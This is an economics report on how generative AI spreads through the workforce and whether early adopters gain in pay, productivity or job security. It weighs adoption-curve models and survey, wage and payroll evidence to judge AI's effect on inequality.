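Each person adopts after seeing enough reports, so the share who have adopted by time t is p(t) = F(E(t)), where E(t) is the number of reports seen by then and F(E) is the share of people who need no more than E reports to adopt. The process can start if some people adopt without any reports, and adoption follows an S-curve when most people want a moderate amount of evidence.

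A cautious person might want more evidence than a bold one, and so adopt later. But evidence accumulates as long as anyone uses the technology, even if the number of users stays the same. Adoption in an office that would stay at 10% if people were waiting for more colleagues to join would start rising again if they were waiting for good results. In this model, caution delays adoption but does not prevent it, provided the technology is worth having.

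### What the curve cannot reveal

All three models can produce curves that look alike. Young plots a contagion curve beside an S-curve that contagion cannot produce, however much people differ in how readily they adopt. Both curves start near zero and reach 50% after 7.5 to 8 units of time, and they are almost indistinguishable by eye. Kandler and Steele likewise show that the usual pattern of adoption is consistent with either social learning or differing thresholds, and suggest that each explains part of it.

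Young shows that some of the models differ in whether growth can speed up after half of the population has adopted. It can under thresholds or social learning, but not under contagion. This test does not yet apply to AI at work, because use has not passed half of American workers in the Real-Time Population Survey. Even after use passes half, the survey may be too imprecise to show whether growth is speeding up, since each round can be off by two or three points. Young describes such tests as no substitute for good data on individuals.

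An S-curve in AI adoption is therefore no evidence for or against caution as the reason people waited.

### Two groups, 18 months apart

The logistic curve can still show how a delay turns into a gap. Suppose two groups follow the same curve, with a growth rate b of 0.8 a year and a ceiling of 100%, but one group runs 1.5 years behind. Eighteen months is about how much longer a cautious farmer typically waited than a risk-neutral one in the example based on Liu's study of Bt cotton. The largest gap between the groups is:

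tanh(b × lag / 4) = tanh(0.8 × 1.5 / 4) ≈ 0.29

A longer lag or faster growth widens the largest gap, because tanh rises from 0 towards 1. In this example, the gap peaks at 29 percentage points, when about 65% of the early group and 35% of the late group have adopted, and falls to 5 points about four years later.

The table compares this with a case where adoption in the late group never exceeds 70%, perhaps because employers ban AI in some of its jobs or because AI is not useful in them. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

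| Time | Early group | Late group, ceiling 100% | Gap | Late group, ceiling 70% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the midpoint | 7% | 2% | 5 points | 2% | 5 points |
| 2 years before | 27% | 10% | 17 points | 7% | 20 points |
| Midpoint | 65% | 35% | 29 points | 25% | 40 points |
| 2 years after | 90% | 73% | 17 points | 51% | 39 points |
| 4 years after | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 65% | 33 points |
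| Eventually | 100% | 100% | None | 70% | 30 points |

In the early years, a gap that will soon shrink looks nearly the same as one that will persist. A survey that found a gap growing from 5 points to between 17 and 20 could not show whether it would close. The difference becomes clear only after the midpoint, when one gap shrinks quickly and the other barely changes.

Whether the gap appears to change also depends on how it is measured. When both groups have a ceiling of 100%, the gap in percentage points opens and closes, but the early group's odds of using the technology are 3.3 times the late group's at every date. People in the late group are still at a disadvantage after the gap in points closes, because they will on average have used the technology for 18 months less.

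### Whether adoption paused in late 2025

Several reports in 2025 suggested that adoption had leveled off, in which case today's gaps might be close to permanent. Futurism's *Working Hands* (2025) cited a Stanford economist's finding that the share of people using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, and an estimate by the fintech company Ramp that use among American businesses had leveled off at around 40%.

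In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. They report that the percentage of workers using generative AI rose sharply in early 2025, then plateaued in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year. In a footnote, they link a late-2025 decline to falling Google searches for ChatGPT and Gemini, though regular users of a chatbot have little need to search for it.

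The Real-Time Population Survey, which uses the same yes-or-no question, found no pause. Bick and colleagues reported that the share of workers answering yes rose from 35.1% in May 2025 to 37.4% in August, 40.7% in November and 43.4% in February 2026. Allen notes that growth in the quarter to November, in the middle of the supposed pause, was the strongest up to then. Also in November, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% of adults used generative AI for any purpose, ten percentage points more than a year earlier.

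The two surveys recruit people from different online panels, and Hartley and colleagues include workers over 65. These differences could explain why the surveys disagree by a few points, but not a fall of nine points in three months. Hartley and colleagues averaged about 4,200 respondents per round, so chance would rarely move the figure by more than two or three points. Either a fifth of users stopped that summer, or the June and September rounds reached different kinds of people. The second explanation is more likely, since no other survey of workers shows such a large fall and 46% is well above the plateau in the 2026 paper.

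Gallup's figures fall in between. According to TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?*, the share of employees using AI was flat in the last quarter of 2025, while the share using it at least a few times a week rose by three points. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reported Gallup's finding that 50% of employees used AI at least a few times a year in February and 28% used it frequently. Gallup's August figures were 53% and 32%. If there was a pause, it seems to have affected how many people tried AI, not how often users turned to it.

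The Real-Time Population Survey and Gallup have since differed in the opposite direction. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure fell by nearly five points between May and August 2026, while Gallup's was higher in August than in February. Pixel Envy's *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*, a criticism of an Economist article about slowing adoption, adds that people may not know when they are using generative AI, because ordinary office software increasingly includes it. The evidence for a lasting plateau in 2025 is weak, and the surveys are too noisy to rule out a short pause.

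Even a real pause would not mean that adoption had reached its ceiling. In the threshold model, adoption stops rising whenever the tools stop improving and starts rising again when they get better.

### Whether places are converging

The longest record of how gaps in AI use change over time covers European firms. In the EU's annual survey, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was about 8% in 2021 and 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The 2025 survey added tools that generate images, video and audio, which may explain some of that year's increase. Bick and colleagues found that countries with an early lead mostly kept it. Country rankings in any two years had a correlation above 0.8. By 2025, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI, compared with less than 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania.

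The leaders also pulled further ahead. The standard deviation of adoption rates across countries, a measure of how far apart they are, rose from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 points in 2025. This looks like evidence of a permanent divide, but a simple delay would have the same effect at this stage. If all countries follow the same logistic curve at different times, the gap between two of them is roughly:

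gap ≈ b × lag × p(1 − p)

As average adoption rose from 8% to 20%, p(1 − p) rose from 0.074 to 0.16. If the lags had stayed the same, the standard deviation would have grown from 4.9 to about 10.7 points, slightly more than it did. The calculation is rough, because 8% and 20% are EU averages and the standard deviation also covers some countries outside the EU. Still, the widening gap between European firms is about what a delay alone would produce.

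The figures for workers are less reassuring. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share using generative AI for their job rose by 3.6 points in the US but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. If these countries were following the American curve with a delay, they should each have gained nearly 3 points by the same formula. But with samples of about 5,000 and 3,000 workers per country, a single country's change could be off by two points either way. The slower growth in all three countries may mean that adoption there will level off at a lower share or that learning is slower, and another round or two of the survey would show whether the slower growth lasts.

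Imas reports that the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks use of the company's chatbot Claude, showed little sign of convergence as of early 2026. Countries and regions that adopted Claude earliest were still ahead. Late adopters could still be catching up despite that lead, as in the table, where the late group stays behind throughout even as the gap closes. The index also covers only Anthropic's products, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT or Gemini would look further behind than it is.

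Imas describes two possible outcomes. In "catch-up", cheaper and better tools, training and investment by employers spread AI use more evenly. In "lock-in", early adopters extend their lead by developing skills and better ways of working. Bick and colleagues, citing Comin and Hobijn, note that earlier technologies usually spread from richer countries to poorer ones. In poor countries, price is a bigger obstacle, and there is a greater risk that adoption will level off at a low rate.

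### Why one curve makes a poor forecast

Forecasts of when late adopters in the United States will catch up depend heavily on which survey dates are used. Workplace adoption in the Real-Time Population Survey was 31.0% in November 2024 and 45.2% in May 2026. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% has a growth rate of 0.41 a year and reaches 90% in 2032. A curve through the 33.3% of August 2024 and the 40.5% of August 2026 has a growth rate of 0.16 and reaches 90% in 2043.

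The ceiling on adoption is just as hard to estimate. A curve with a ceiling of 60% and a growth rate of 0.70 also passes through the November 2024 and May 2026 figures. Like the curve with a ceiling of 100%, it comes within about one percentage point of every survey in between. For May 2027, the 60% curve predicts adoption of 52% and the 100% curve predicts 55%, a difference too small for a single survey to detect. For May 2030, they predict 59% and 81%.

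A fixed curve also assumes that the technology stays the same, but hybrid corn's yields rose and its price fell, and Griliches later described both changes as major driving forces of its spread. Stokey (2021) argues that early adoption makes later adoption easier, because a technology improves and becomes cheaper to adopt as it spreads. For generative AI, this could increase the share of workers who eventually adopt it. Cautious workers have less reason to avoid a tool that makes fewer mistakes, and workers don't have to decide to adopt one that is built into their word processor. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound partly because people may not count AI that runs in the background, such as the summaries in Google's search results.

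Improvements in AI can also slow adoption, because people who hear that a better version is coming have a reason to wait. Imas points out that workers and employers face the cost of adopting AI repeatedly, because the tools and the ways of working with them keep changing.

Each new kind of tool may therefore have its own adoption curve. Suppose a new kind arrives every three years, first chatbots, then agents that carry out whole tasks, then something else, and one group always adopts 18 months after the other. At the growth rates in the table, the gap on each tool would reach 29 points and then close, but a gap on the next tool would open before the old one had closed. The late group would always trail on the newest tool, while a survey that asks only whether people use generative AI for their job would show that it had caught up.

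## Whether adopting early pays

A group that starts late may trail on every new kind of AI tool, but this widens inequality only if early users gain something that later users cannot soon match. To test this, the third premise of the argument about cautious workers, we need to separate four possible gains: saving time on a task, getting more done overall, earning more, and being less likely to lose one's job. One does not guarantee the next. A bookkeeper who finishes the invoices an hour early may get a raise or just more invoices, and if every bookkeeper finishes early, the firm may need fewer of them.

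### How long a head start lasts

Early users could earn more because their skill is scarce. If only a few paralegals can review contracts reliably with AI, law firms will bid up their pay until enough others have learned. Early users could also stay ahead through practice, since people who use a tool learn which tasks it suits and where it makes mistakes. An early start may also lead to a better job. That advantage is the most likely to last, because someone promoted in 2025 for knowing AI may keep the higher salary after everyone else has learned it.

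Late adopters have advantages too. They get cheaper and more reliable tools, can avoid other people's mistakes, and don't spend time learning things that soon stop being useful. Chari and Hopenhayn's 1991 model of technology adoption assumes an extreme case, in which a worker's skills apply to only one version of a technology.

Suppose each year of using AI adds one unit of skill, and existing skill goes out of date at a rate of δ. If one worker starts L years before another, then t years after the second worker starts, the first is ahead by:

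lead = [(1 − e^(−δL)) / δ] × e^(−δt)

If δ is 0.5, about 39% of a worker's skill goes out of date within a year. A worker who starts 18 months before another is then 1.06 units ahead when the second worker begins, but only 0.24 units ahead three years later. If skills never went out of date, the lead would stay at 1.5 units. Rapid change in AI tools therefore makes the lead shrink faster, unless the early worker has already used it to get a better job.

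### Who learns first, and what happens to pay

Francesco Caselli's *Technological Revolutions* (1999) models what a new technology does to pay when some workers find it harder to learn than others. In a simplified version, a worker with an amount k of machinery of type j produces:

y = A_j × k^α

A_j is how productive that type of machine is, and the worker receives a share 1 − α of the output as pay. Investors move their money to whichever machines earn more, until both types earn the same return. Workers with the new machines then earn more than workers with the old ones, by the ratio:

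w_new / w_old = (A_new / A_old)^(1 / (1 − α))

If α is one-third and the new machines are 10% more productive, the ratio is about 1.154, so the pay gap is about 15.4%. Workers learn to use the new machines if the extra pay is worth more to them than the cost of learning, so those who learn easily go first. Their attitude to risk doesn't affect this choice. The table shows how pay changes when half of the workers learn at first, with everyone's original pay set at 100.

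| Stage | Fast learners | Slow learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new machines | 100.0 | 100.0 | None |
| Half have learned, total capital unchanged | 112.6 | 97.6 | 15.4% |
| Savings have brought the return on capital back to its old level | 115.4 | 100.0 | 15.4% |
| Learning becomes cheap and everyone switches | 115.4 | 115.4 | None |

Slow learners' pay falls at first, although their work is unchanged, because investors move money out of the machines slow learners use to equip the fast learners. Their pay then recovers as capital grows, but the gap between the groups stays the same until learning becomes cheap. After that, the fast learners' only advantage is the extra pay they earned in the meantime. If the gap lasted five years, that extra pay would come to about three-quarters of a year's original pay, minus the cost of learning.

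The model fits chatbots imperfectly because subscriptions are cheap, so equipping one worker takes little capital away from another. Caselli also considers the opposite case, in which new machines are easier to learn than old ones. Capital then moves toward slow learners, and fast learners' pay falls. Chatbots may be closer to this case when they let a newcomer do work that used to require years of training.

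### Computer users and pencil users

Economists have had a similar argument about office computers. Using US survey data from 1984 to 1989, Krueger (1993) estimated in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* that people who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who did not. He calculated that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the financial return to education in the 1980s. Occupations where computer use grew most also had above-average wage growth.

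If the premium came from a scarce skill, it should have shrunk as more people learned to use computers, unless employers' demand for the skill grew just as fast. But *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a critique of Krueger's estimates, points out that the link between computer use and pay stayed stable from 1984 to 1993, while the share of workers using computers rose from 25% to 47%. The premium was also about as large as the return to two years of schooling, which seems far too much for learning to use a computer.

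The best-known criticism came from DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*. They found a similar premium for computer users in three large German surveys, but the same method also showed that workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, or who sat down to work, earned much more than similar workers who did not. Giving workers pencils would not raise their pay. Pencil users tend to have better-paid jobs for other reasons, not all of which the surveys recorded.

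In general, a pay gap between users and non-users has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the tool + gap that would exist without the tool

The German results show that the second part can be large even when researchers compare people with similar education and experience. They show that this method would have found a premium whether or not computers affected pay, so they do not rule out an effect. Spitz-Oener (2007) writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on computers and wages effectively came to a halt after this finding.

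A better method follows the same people over time. Hofer and Riedel, in *Computer use and wage structure*, describe how Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz did this in 1999 with French data and individual fixed effects. In France, computer users were already better paid before they started using computers.

### Pay before and after ChatGPT

AI users earn more than non-users, as computer users did. Buechel and Pourkhataei Monsef analyzed Germany's Socio-Economic Panel for 2020, when 37% of employees worked with an AI application, and found that these employees earned 4% more per hour on average. They earned this premium however intensively they used AI. If AI itself raised pay, heavier users should probably have gained more, so the pattern suggests that better-paid people were more likely to use it. The gains in speed and creativity that AI users reported to Gallup are hard to interpret for the same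 reason. Jones noted that these users already tended to hold better jobs.

The best evidence on whether AI raises pay comes from the latest version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, which linked Danish workers' survey answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation. The records run from well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2024. The economists used difference-in-differences, which compares how much pay changed for users and for non-users. Suppose users earned $54,500 before ChatGPT and $55,590 two years later, while non-users earned $50,000 and then $51,000. Users earned 9% more at both dates, but both groups' pay grew by 2%, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be zero.

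The real results were much like this example. Compared with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, users earned about 9% more if their employers encouraged chatbots and about 4% more if they did not. The comparisons were within the same occupation and sex, and between people of similar age and experience. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, and neither grew afterwards. The monthly estimates rule out an effect on earnings of more than 3%, and an estimate that pools the months and allows for earlier trends rules out more than 2%. Hours and hourly wages did not change either.

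Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effects among the people most likely to benefit: daily users, people who had adopted chatbots by late 2023, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and people whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training. They found no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations, including software development and marketing, where pay is fairly flexible. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

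The invented example at the start of this report assumed that using AI raises pay by 5%. The Danish results rule out a gain that large in the first two years, but not a smaller one. The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported average time savings of 3%. If employers passed a quarter of that on as pay, earnings would rise by less than 1%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The records also end in December 2024, and AI tools have become much more capable since then.

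Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect AI has on both. If chatbots lowered every accountant's pay equally, the gap between accountants who use them and those who don't would stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small in Denmark, because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of the country's earnings and hours, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

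American research finds differences in pay trends between occupations. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes a paper that found wage growth has slowed more since 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. Kawaguchi's *AI and Employment* describes Johnston and Makridis's finding that pay rose in industries and states where AI tends to help workers and fell where it tends to replace them. Both studies measured exposure to AI rather than use of it, so they do not show whether early users did better than their colleagues. But they suggest that adopting AI early is worth less in an occupation where pay is falling for everyone.

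### From time saved to pay

Gains on individual tasks are much larger than any gains in pay. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which AI raised productivity by roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in real workplaces. Most of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, which make up only part of anyone's job.

*Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa, 2026) finds a much smaller gain across a whole job than on the tasks done with AI. Morikawa surveyed workers in Japan's machinery industry and multiplied the share of tasks each person did with AI by how much more efficient they felt on those tasks. In November 2025, users did 11.5% of their tasks with AI on average and felt 18.8% more efficient on them. The average gain across all of a user's work was 3.4%, and half of users gained 1% or less.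 In the US, Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saves 2.3% of all workers' hours, counting non-users as saving nothing.

Time savings vary widely around these averages. In Lazer and colleagues' Northeastern survey from the summer of 2026, 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% saved between one and eight hours, and the remaining two-thirds either did not use AI regularly or saved less than an hour.

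The hours saved went mostly to higher-income workers. In households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54% of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 19% in households with incomes under $50,000. When the researchers valued each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers received 68% of the total benefit. Because this method values an hour more highly in richer households, it shows how unequal the benefits would be if pay matched the time saved, not how much anyone earned.

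Most of the difference in time saved by education comes from adoption. Among workers with graduate degrees, 74% used AI at least monthly and 59% saved at least an hour a week, or about 80% of users. Among high school graduates, 30% used AI at least monthly and 20% saved at least an hour a week, or about two-thirds of users. If 74% of high school graduates had used AI and two-thirds of those users had still saved an hour, 49% of all high school graduates would have done so, cutting the gap from 39 percentage points to about 10. The gap would probably shrink by less than this, because people who do not use AI yet may have less use for it.

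The workers who save the most time are not necessarily early adopters, and saving time does not necessarily raise pay. The earnings of Danish workers who saved more than an hour a day grew no faster than those of other workers. Among Danish chatbot users, 85% spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks and fewer than 10% took more breaks, so they may have produced more without being paid more.

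Employers may also come to expect more. Lazer and colleagues report that 66% of workers at places where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Early users might lose the time they save once everyone is expected to work faster. Late adopters at the same workplace could be worse off, since they may face the higher expectations before they have learned to save time.

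Humlum and Vestergaard consider other reasons why pay did not rise. Employers may be reluctant to reward workers for using tools the firm did not endorse. Workers may accept the same pay in return for easier or more interesting work, which benefits early users but does not show up in pay records. Some may overestimate how much time they save. Central wage agreements, such as those for Danish teachers, cannot be the whole explanation, because pay did not rise faster for software developers who negotiate individually.

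### Whether experience improves results

Early users may still build up skill that helps them later. Morikawa surveyed the same 1,609 people in November 2024 and November 2025, which helps to test this. Among people who used AI in both years, the average gain across all their work rose from 5.3% to 6.0%. People who started during the year gained only 1.9% on average. The difference remained when he accounted for education, income, hours and other characteristics.

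Morikawa attributes these results to both learning and selection, meaning that people whose work suits AI tend to adopt it first. Selection seems to matter more. The gap between continuing and new users was 4.1 points in 2025, but continuing users' gains had risen by only 0.7 points over the year, and some of that rise may reflect better tools. Despite any improvement in the tools, new users felt only 14.9% more efficient on the tasks they did with AI, compared with 21.0% for all users a year earlier. They probably had less suitable work, so starting earlier might not have helped them much.

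People who stop using AI also distort the comparison. About one in six of the 2024 users had stopped by 2025. Their perceived efficiency gain per task had been about the same as that of people who continued, but they had used AI for only about half as many of their tasks, so their average gain was 1.7%. Their leaving raised the average among users.

Anthropic (2026) studied Claude conversations from February 2026, using Claude to judge whether each one had succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was three points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and four when the researchers also accounted for the version of Claude, the type of use and the country.

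Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. The second effect alone could produce a five-point gap. Suppose half of new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 65%. If the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users succeed 70% of the time, even though nobody has improved. Researchers would have to follow the same users from sign-up, including those who leave, to separate learning from selection.

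Success rates may also understate what experienced users can do, because people who ask only for simple emails rarely see failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled users took on more complex tasks than novices and also ran into more failures, with at least one sign of failure in 64% of their conversations.

Skill at using AI is also different from skill at working without it. In an experiment with puzzles based on Connect Four, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) sorted participants into "Solvers" and "Strugglers" after they worked on a puzzle with an AI assistant. People who used generative AI more than a few times a week were disproportionately Strugglers. The researchers call this result exploratory, and it does not show that AI use caused the difference, since people who find such puzzles hard may be more likely to turn to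 AI. But if frequent use weakens other skills, adopting early could have a downside.

### Better jobs and job security

Humlum and Vestergaard found one clear difference between chatbot users and non-users in the Danish records, which was that users became more likely to have switched occupations after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, users were working more in their newest occupation than non-users were, by about 4% of a full-time job. The two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT came out. The link was strongest for people who moved into IT support, and there was none for teachers or accountants, who need formal qualifications.

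The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster from November 2022 to December 2024 than those of other Danes employed in both months. About 3 points of this came from moving into occupations that generally pay more. If getting into a better occupation is the main benefit of an early start, that benefit could last longer than any advantage in using the tools.

However, the 12-point figure compares people who changed occupation with a group in which most people probably did not, and people often change occupation because the new job pays more. A fairer test would compare users who switched with non-users who switched. The economists also note that ChatGPT may not have helped people to move. Someone who has just started an unfamiliar job may turn to it for help.

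Even if chatbots caused all of the extra switching, they would have raised average pay only slightly so far. If the 4% difference is the extra share of users who switched, and each of them gained 12 points, average earnings among users would rise by about 0.5%. This is well within the 2% limit, so the Danish results are compatible with a small number of early users gaining a lot.

There is less evidence on job security. The 2024 Danish survey covered only people working in the 11 occupations that June, so it missed anyone who had lost such a job and not found another, and it cannot show whether early users were less likely to lose theirs. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also used the records to follow people who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT came out, including those who later left. Workers whose employers went on to encourage chatbots did not lose hours compared with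 workers elsewhere, and they were no more likely to change occupation. But this compares employers, so it does not show whether people who avoid chatbots are more likely to lose their jobs than colleagues in the same office who use them.

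## What uneven adoption could do to inequality

The last premise of the argument about cautious workers is that early adopters of AI gain enough to widen gaps in pay and employment. Nobody has yet measured a lasting gain, so anyone estimating its effect on inequality has to assume one. Uneven adoption could widen the gap in average pay between two groups, such as men and women, or the spread of pay among all workers, and these need separate calculations.

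### Pay gaps between groups

If the AI wage premium, the extra pay that using AI itself brings, is the same for everyone, then:

added pay gap ≈ adoption gap × AI wage premium

| Adoption gap | 2% premium | 5% premium | 15% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 15 points | 0.30% | 0.75% | 2.25% |
| 30 points | 0.60% | 1.50% | 4.50% |

With a 15-point gap and a 5% premium, the pay gap grows by 0.75%, or $375 a year on a salary of $50,000. The 2% column is closest to the Danish evidence, which ruled out a larger effect by the end of 2024. A 15% premium would match the top of Krueger's range for office computers, which was probably too high. Some adoption gaps are wider than 30 points. In the Northeastern survey, adoption was 44 points higher among workers with graduate degrees than among high school graduates, which would add 2.2% to the pay gap between them at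 a 5% premium.

Risk attitude would account for only part of any of these figures. If it explained a fifth of a 15-point adoption gap, it would add 0.15% to the pay gap at a 5% premium, or $75 a year on the same salary. In the rough estimate based on Liu's cotton farmers, risk aversion accounted for a 1.2-point adoption gap between men and women, which would be worth 0.06% of pay, or $30 a year.

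The premium may also differ between groups, and this difference can matter more than who adopts. Suppose 45% of men and 40% of women use AI, and that it raises men's pay by 5% but women's by only 3%, perhaps because colleagues think less of women who use it. Men's average pay then rises by 2.25% and women's by 1.2%, a difference of 1.05 percentage points. If women adopted at the same rate as men, the difference would still be 0.9 points. The premium could also be larger for women, since the Norwegian managers rated women with top grades more highly when they listed AI skills but did not do the same for men.

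### The spread of pay among all workers

Economists often measure the spread of pay by the variance of its logarithm, because a given difference in log pay is roughly the same percentage difference at any level of pay. If a share a of workers adopt AI and their log pay rises by δ, the variance grows by:

δ²a(1 − a) + 2δ × Cov(pay, adoption)

Here "pay" means log pay before AI. The covariance is positive if better-paid people are more likely to adopt, and it equals a(1 − a) times the difference between adopters' and non-adopters' average log pay before AI.

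Suppose 45% of workers adopt AI, adopters gain a 5% wage premium, and they already earned about 25% more than other workers. The premium then raises the variance of log wages by about 0.0068. Of that, 0.0006 comes from some workers getting a premium while others don't. The other 0.0062 comes from the premium going to workers who were already better paid, and it would be zero if adopters were a random sample of workers.

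The total is still small. If log pay follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, a worker at the 90th percentile earns 4.65 times as much as one at the 10th. AI would raise this ratio to 4.72. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 100 when one person earns everything, would rise by about 0.3 points.

The evidence suggests that higher-paid workers are more likely to use AI at work. In December 2024, Hartley and colleagues found that about 20% of workers earning under $50,000 used generative AI at work, compared with nearly 50% of those earning over $200,000. The pattern may be repeating with AI agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent settings saved on the software site GitHub, found that agent use was higher in better-paid occupations. The link weakened when the researchers accounted for how well current tools could handle each occupation's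 tasks, and it reversed among the most educated occupations.

Risk attitude probably contributes little to this covariance. A 25% pay lead for adopters implies a correlation of about 0.21 between pay and adoption. Suppose willingness to take risks has a correlation of 0.15 with pay, and an increase of one standard deviation in it goes with an increase of 0.10 standard deviations in adoption. Those invented figures would produce a correlation of 0.015 between pay and adoption, about 7% of the total.

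The formula also implies that inequality from a uniform premium is temporary, because the factor a(1 − a) is largest when half of workers have adopted and falls to zero when all have. How long that takes depends on whether late adopters catch up or level off at a lower rate.

### When AI helps weaker workers most

Many experiments contradict the assumption that the premium from AI is the same for all workers. Imas describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of a company that gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. Productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30% to 35% among less experienced agents, while the best fifth of agents gained almost no speed and their work got slightly worse. Three other studies in Imas's review, including one of writing tasks and one of software developers, also found larger gains for less experienced or weaker workers.

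If pay followed productivity, AI would narrow pay gaps within such jobs. But as in most trials of AI, the participants did not choose whether to adopt it or, usually, what to use it for.

Otis and colleagues gave users more choice in a trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners. A random group of the owners got an AI adviser that they could message on WhatsApp about anything. On average, the adviser had no effect on business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well saw revenue rise by more than 15%, while those who had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. According to Imas, the AI gave both groups the same kinds of advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder and vaguer problems, for which the advice was less usable.

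Suppose one owner earns twice as much revenue as another. If the first owner's revenue rises 15% and the second's falls 8%, the first will then earn 2.5 times as much. The comparison covers only 640 people, split into subgroups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it shows that giving everyone access does not necessarily equalize results.

In the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, inexperienced people gained most on simple tasks, but results on complex tasks were mixed. At Google, for example, Paradis and colleagues found larger effects among more experienced developers, and Imas suggests that experience helps them check the AI's code.

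Some of the gain from using AI on simple tasks may not last. People in several experiments submitted the AI's answer unchanged, which raises output without teaching them anything. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who left most of the work to an AI scored below 40% on a test afterwards, while those who asked it for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without AI.

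Novices are also not necessarily low earners. A first-year lawyer earns more than an experienced cleaner, so an AI that helps new lawyers would narrow pay gaps among lawyers but widen the gap between lawyers and cleaners.

### Catch-up and lock-in

The contrast between assigned and voluntary use also distinguishes the two outcomes Imas describes, catch-up and lock-in. Under catch-up, the equalizing effect found in the experiments would eventually appear across the economy, while under lock-in the gains would go mainly to people who are already ahead.

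A hypothetical economy illustrates how much adoption and gains from AI each contribute to inequality. Half of its workers earn $100 a day and half earn $150. At first, 20% of the lower-paid half and 50% of the higher-paid half use AI, matching the rates at the bottom and top of Hartley and colleagues' income scale.

| Case | Lower-paid average | Higher-paid average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100.00 | $150.00 | 1.50 |
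| All users gain 5% | $101.00 | $153.75 | 1.52 |
| Lower-paid users gain 15%, higher-paid users 3% | $103.00 | $152.25 | 1.48 |
| Catch-up: the same gains, and everyone uses AI | $115.00 | $154.50 | 1.34 |
| Lock-in: adoption stays the same, lower-paid users gain 5%, higher-paid users 10% | $101.00 | $157.50 | 1.56 |

At these adoption rates, inequality falls only if lower-paid users gain more than 2.5 times as much as higher-paid users. The customer-support study found a difference that large, but it compared workers in one job and measured output, not pay. Most of the potential narrowing would come from more lower-paid workers using AI, so the experiments show a possible future rather than a current trend.

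Workplace surveys are more consistent with lock-in. In one by Boston Consulting Group, cited by Imas, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of frontline workers. In organizations whose leaders supported AI, 82% of employees used it regularly, compared with 41% elsewhere. Only 25% of frontline workers had that support. Supportive leaders may also run organizations where AI is more useful, so support probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

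### When adopters' own jobs are at risk

The calculations so far assume that adopters keep their jobs. But the abilities that make AI useful in an occupation may also let employers manage with fewer people. The groups that adopt first would then be among the first to lose work, and cautious workers in occupations where AI is less useful, such as plumbing, could end up better off than early adopters in occupations such as translation.

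The most detailed evidence concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

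Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. The economists also sorted occupations by whether Claude users mainly handed tasks over to it or worked on them with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over, but not where they mainly worked with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations tend to need a degree, and accounting for this roughly halves the estimate for the most exposed fifth, from 18 points to 9. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then declined, although they are now about 17 points below their pre-pandemic level. In a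 national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

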